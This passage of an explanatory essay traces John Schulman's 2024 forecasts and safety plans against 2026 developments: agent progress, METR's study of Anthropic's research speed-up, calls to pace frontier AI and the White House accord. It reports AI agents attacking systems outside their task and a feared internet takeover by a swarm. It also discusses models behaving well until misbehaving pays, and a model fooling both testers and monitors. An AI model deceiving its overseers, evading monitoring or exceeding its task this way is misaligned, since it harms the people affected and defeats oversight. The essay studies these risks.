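Tests on ordinary office work gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google had found in their own internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam criticises the extrapolations, which other people made with the help of a separate capability index, so his comparison doesn't show that METR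 measured its own tasks wrongly. But it does suggest that a model's horizon on real research work is far shorter than the headline number.

Schulman also listed more mundane obstacles, such as whether a model could use an interface or had the access it needed, which he thought would probably not last long. Models learned to use ordinary websites by sight fairly soon. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer from screenshots, and OpenAI followed with its Operator agent in January 2025. But using websites well has taken longer. In September 2026 O'Neill still thought a full remote worker would take about twice as long to arrive if it had to work through a browser instead of a good programming interface. This also supports Schulman's hunch that sites would want a text version for AI.

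The helpful colleague Schulman described has arrived in part. An advertisement on the page of Patel's September 2026 episode describes an agent that detects when an editor posts a rough cut, opens the transcript on its own computer, applies a file of Patel's preferences and sends him its choice of clips. The advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent works. The agent matches Schulman's description, including the work in the background, although its knowledge of Patel's taste comes from a file somebody gave it.

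That file is a workaround for a problem Patel and Schulman discussed in 2024. Patel said that models learned in two ways. Training is very inefficient and uses trillions of tokens. A model can also learn from a few examples in the text it is given, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. He asked about something in between. Schulman agreed that current systems lacked it, partly because the amount of text a model could take in at once had been growing so fast that nobody had much reason to look for it. He expected long tasks to expose the gap, since they require a model to learn and remember along the way. He thought developers would end up combining long inputs with some fine-tuning during the task, and with models that can identify gaps in their knowledge and find the missing information.

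By September 2026 developers had made some progress on this. O'Neill said that Cursor checks a new version of its Composer model every five hours and deploys it only if it scores better. Updating a model for one company or one task is harder. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small rounds of supervised fine-tuning, a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. RL does less damage because it changes the model so little, but this also means it can't add much new knowledge. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argued that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities, and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work.

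### His forecasts in September 2026

At the end of the September episode Patel asked all three guests for quick estimates. 张 reports these answers, counted from that month:

| | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote worker that can carry out complex month-long projects with other people | about 1 year, good at some things and less good at others | 3 years | about 1 year with good programming interfaces, 2 through a browser |
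| Tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
| AI that beats top experts at all work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | about 5 years | 5 to 10 years |

Schulman's dates have hardly moved since 2024. He said then that AI might replace him at his own job in "maybe five years", or about 2029. His September 2026 forecast of three to four years points to late 2029 or 2030, for something considerably more ambitious. His 2024 estimate of "two or three years" for AGI pointed to 2026 or 2027, and he now expects a usable but uneven remote worker in autumn 2027. If an AI colleague has to be dependable to count as AGI, that date has slipped.

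He was more optimistic than the other two partly because he considered AI research relatively easy for AI, since so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill disagreed because he thought his own bottleneck was taking in information and deciding which experiment to run next. He regarded automating AI research as roughly equivalent to beating experts everywhere. Millidge pointed to the many odd tasks in real jobs that AI could learn in principle, but that nobody may bother to devote computing power to.

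Schulman had doubts of his own. When Patel asked for the most likely technical reason why 2036 might not be full of superintelligent AI, Schulman replied that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but users then find tasks where its judgment is worse or it can't check its own work. People announce that AGI has arrived, and after a month or so the model "starts to feel dumb". He couldn't say how many more times this would happen. He also said that a model may write far more code than a person, but "it doesn't make you 100X more productive".

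The best outside evidence on this came two months later from Schulman's former employer, Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks, looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

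These numbers are uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much that evidence supports the numbers.

A doubled rate of progress also doesn't show how close researchers are to Schulman's tenfold gain in productivity. A laboratory's progress also depends on how many chips it has for experiments, so its researchers could get ten times as much done without its models improving ten times as fast. The assessment is least informative about judgment, which Schulman considered the bottleneck, because much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious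 obstacle to progress accelerating further over the next year, which fits Schulman's two-year estimate better than O'Neill's estimate of five to ten years.

The finding helped change Patel's mind. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He also cited Anthropic's own figure that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027.

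## What did he think labs should do if AGI came early?

Schulman couldn't say what else would hold back a model that worked coherently for long periods, so Patel told him that OpenAI should be planning for AGI to arrive very soon. Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable, and Patel asked what the plan was.

Schulman said OpenAI would want to be careful and "might want to slow down a little bit" on training and deployment until it was fairly sure it could deal with the system safely. It would need a good idea of what the model could and would do. Patel objected that OpenAI was presumably careful already, since it tested models before releasing them. Schulman replied that the company might not train an even smarter version, or might train it only in a properly sealed-off computer environment, and that it might limit how widely it deployed the model it had.

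### A pause among rivals

Patel then pointed out that if AGI came early because it was easier to build than everyone had thought, other companies would reach it too while OpenAI waited.

Schulman found the game theory "a little tough to think through". A developer that waits alone loses its lead, and the world is no safer if a rival releases a similar system the next month. He concluded that the larger developers would have to agree on limits to deployment or further training. Otherwise each would try to stay ahead, perhaps by compromising on safety. He thought they could probably agree, because training the largest models is so expensive and complicated that few organisations can do it.

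The small number of developers makes an agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't remove anyone's incentive to break it. Schulman admitted he wasn't sure how to keep the agreement going for long. Late in the interview, he said a company can catch up "to a large extent" by training on the outputs of someone else's model. So an agreement that stopped the leaders from training new models but let them keep selling existing ones would give smaller companies time to close the gap.

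Patel kept asking what the pause would be for. Schulman first listed things developers could stop doing, such as riskier types of training. Patel asked again what they would be waiting for, and Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that." When Patel asked why coordination would lead to a good outcome, Schulman said companies could deploy once they were reasonably coordinated and felt able to solve the technical problems of alignment well enough. That would end the pause, but the companies themselves would decide when they had reached that point, and they would have much to gain from deciding early.

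### Conditions for releasing a powerful model

Patel asked what evidence would show that a system wouldn't attempt a coup or help someone else carry one out. Schulman said he would rather not have to settle the question all at once. He hoped developers would keep releasing models that were each a little better than the last, and make sure safety and alignment improved in step with capability. If things started to look scary, they could slow down. He didn't want everyone to lock their systems away and release them later, because he thought this would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". A model released after a long pause might be far more capable than anything people outside the companies had dealt with.

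Gradual release works best when mistakes show up early and do limited damage. It works less well if a model behaves properly until it is capable enough to gain from misbehaving, because the earlier releases would have given false reassurance. It also does little about models that a company uses internally before releasing them, which had become a central worry by 2026.

If capability jumped suddenly instead, Schulman said he couldn't give a generic answer about when a model would be safe to release. But he would want developers to do things like simulate the deployment and have people attack the system, under conditions much more likely to produce a failure than the planned use. He would also want several layers of protection: a model that seems really well behaved, strong resistance to severe misuse, and monitoring that would immediately detect trouble, perhaps with another system watching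 the deployed AIs.

Several layers of protection are less useful if they tend to fail together. If each of the three has a one-in-ten chance of missing a particular danger, and the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But a model that can fool the people testing its behaviour may also fool the monitor. In the worst case, the layers always fail together, and the chance that all three miss the danger is still one in ten.

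Schulman also wanted many tests during training, for misbehaviour and for sudden jumps in ability. He didn't think this was urgent in May 2024, because it was still hard to get models to do anything coherent.

### Keeping people in charge of firms

The same difficulty came up about an hour into the interview, when Patel asked what would happen once AI could run entire companies. Schulman hoped that people would still oversee the important decisions, even if a model could run a successful business by itself. Patel doubted that competition would allow it, and compared the situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

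Overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

In a firm, h would be the share of the work that stays with people and s would be how much faster AI does the rest. If people account for a fifth of the time and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the firm works about 3.6 times as fast as before. A rival that removes the people works ten times as fast. If AI gets to a hundred times as fast, the first firm reaches only 4.8 times its original speed, and it can never exceed five times. Patel thought firms and countries that kept people involved would therefore lose to those that didn't.

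Schulman accepted that if this happened, there would have to be a rule against running a whole company without people. Patel asked how anybody could define the important processes, monitor every firm in the world, and deal with China if it refused to take part. Schulman said that either every country or every model provider would have to agree to the rule. The second option involves far fewer parties and is much like the coordination he had proposed for an early AGI, except that this agreement would have to last indefinitely.

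His better argument was that firms run entirely by AI might not outperform firms that keep people involved. They might do well most of the time but occasionally fail badly, because AI needs more examples than people do and may mishandle very strange situations. He expected AI-run firms to look better in the short term but still have serious problems, which would give companies a practical reason to keep people involved, at least for a while.

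Competition might take a long time to expose a weakness like that. Suppose an AI-run firm grows 5% a year faster than its rivals but has a 6% chance each year of collapsing completely. This is a losing bet on average, but after five years 73% of such firms would still be in business, each about 28% larger than its rivals. Investors might well conclude that the people had been unnecessary.

Schulman suggested that making people liable for what their AI does would change the incentives a bit. Liability would help most where a firm's failures hurt others, since the firm would otherwise have little reason to avoid them, but a bankrupt firm can't pay for a catastrophe. He also said it might be fine to let AIs run firms if somebody had completely solved alignment and the AIs were better at running everything and more accountable to people than people are, though he thought that was pretty far off.

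### Was it a plan?

Mowshowitz had criticised Schulman's answer on instrumental convergence but was kinder about this part of the interview. He said he had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving early at several companies at once, and thought Schulman's guesses were about as helpful as anyone could hope for. He also thought Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was far less confused about this than most people in similar positions.

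Mowshowitz was much more critical of Schulman's lack of alarm. Schulman expected AI to be able to do his job in about five years, yet Mowshowitz thought Schulman's proposed measures suited a world of somewhat better assistants. Mowshowitz also thought Schulman was relying on gradual progress and on present methods continuing to work. Mowshowitz expected those methods to fail with a system that could outsmart the people using them.

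Some readers thought even this was too generous. One replied to Mowshowitz that Schulman kept saying "maybe" about measures that should have been the bare minimum, such as training a dangerous model in isolation, and that he seemed to be guessing from experience rather than describing anything OpenAI had prepared. The company's talk of safety looked like lip service to this reader.

Schulman was improvising and made little effort to hide it. But he was answering a hypothetical he considered unlikely, and he was not yet responsible for OpenAI's alignment work. OpenAI also had more written policy than he mentioned. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set risk levels above which it would not deploy a model or develop it further. That document covered only what OpenAI would do by itself, though, and Patel was asking about several companies at once, a situation for which Schulman had no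 existing plan to cite.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Schulman argued in 2024 that a pause would need coordination. By that reasoning, a lab's promise to pause alone would be hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

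In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed coordination instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, some of them sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments.

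The leaders of the other three big laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. At the time, these endorsements seemed to support Schulman's guess that such a small number of developers could coordinate.

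The four men had agreed on a direction, but only the first step came with promises. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). None of the four named a limit on his company's rate of progress.

Competition law was one obstacle that Schulman didn't mention in 2024. Companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can hire evaluators without an exemption but might need one to agree with a competitor on when to train the next model.

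China was the other problem. Amodei accepted that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese developers would overtake them. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was just a bid for rules that would favour them, or an election stunt.

The White House did not want a slowdown. ABC News listed pushback from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated effort, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September, Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He called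 it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies endorsed four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as letting companies press ahead and police themselves, and reports no limit on how fast they may go. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only a start.

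The accord comes closest to the agreement Schulman had in mind, but it covers the monitoring he proposed much better than the limits on training and deployment. Governments had agreed on even less. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't commit either side to slow down.

### Until what?

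Amodei's September essay took up the question Schulman couldn't answer. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the risks of agents on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good answer to what a slowdown would be for, but he doesn't say what researchers would have to find before it could end.

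Amodei also opposed a pause. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that stopping development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

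Anthropic adopted some measures without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (its parameters) and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

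In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own experimental wait of 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue in the meantime. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The estimates are consistent with Amodei's remark that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead without putting off the danger by much.

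Lifland would go much further. He wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume, as slowly as they can without losing to China, only if the talks fail. The proposals therefore differ in what would bring them to an end:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
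| Anthropic's halt to general releases of new frontier models | In force | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic's delay to its next pre-training run | In force | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Adopted as an experiment | 14 days |
| The same wait for all frontier companies | Proposed to Congress | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
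| A stop to AI research and development | Proposed by Lifland | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely, or failure to reach a deal with China |

The waiting periods end on a set date, even if nobody has learned anything by then. Anthropic's release halt comes closest to answering Patel because it is tied to a particular safeguard, but Anthropic decides when that safeguard is good enough. Lifland's condition is the most demanding and the vaguest. He doesn't think developers are just a year or two from meeting it, and he says disputed judgements about which models to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

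Other critics thought Amodei was offering far too little. Häggström had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he did not accept Amodei's assurance that careful work and moderate caution would make the risks of later systems very small. He had raised a similar objection to Schulman in 2024, when he expected familiar methods to stop working on much more capable systems.

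METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows that the evidence fell well short of what Schulman had said he would want. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Together with the release halt over misuse classifiers, these findings mean that all three of Schulman's layers had known weaknesses at a company that puts unusual effort into them. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and that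 reason weakens as models become more capable.
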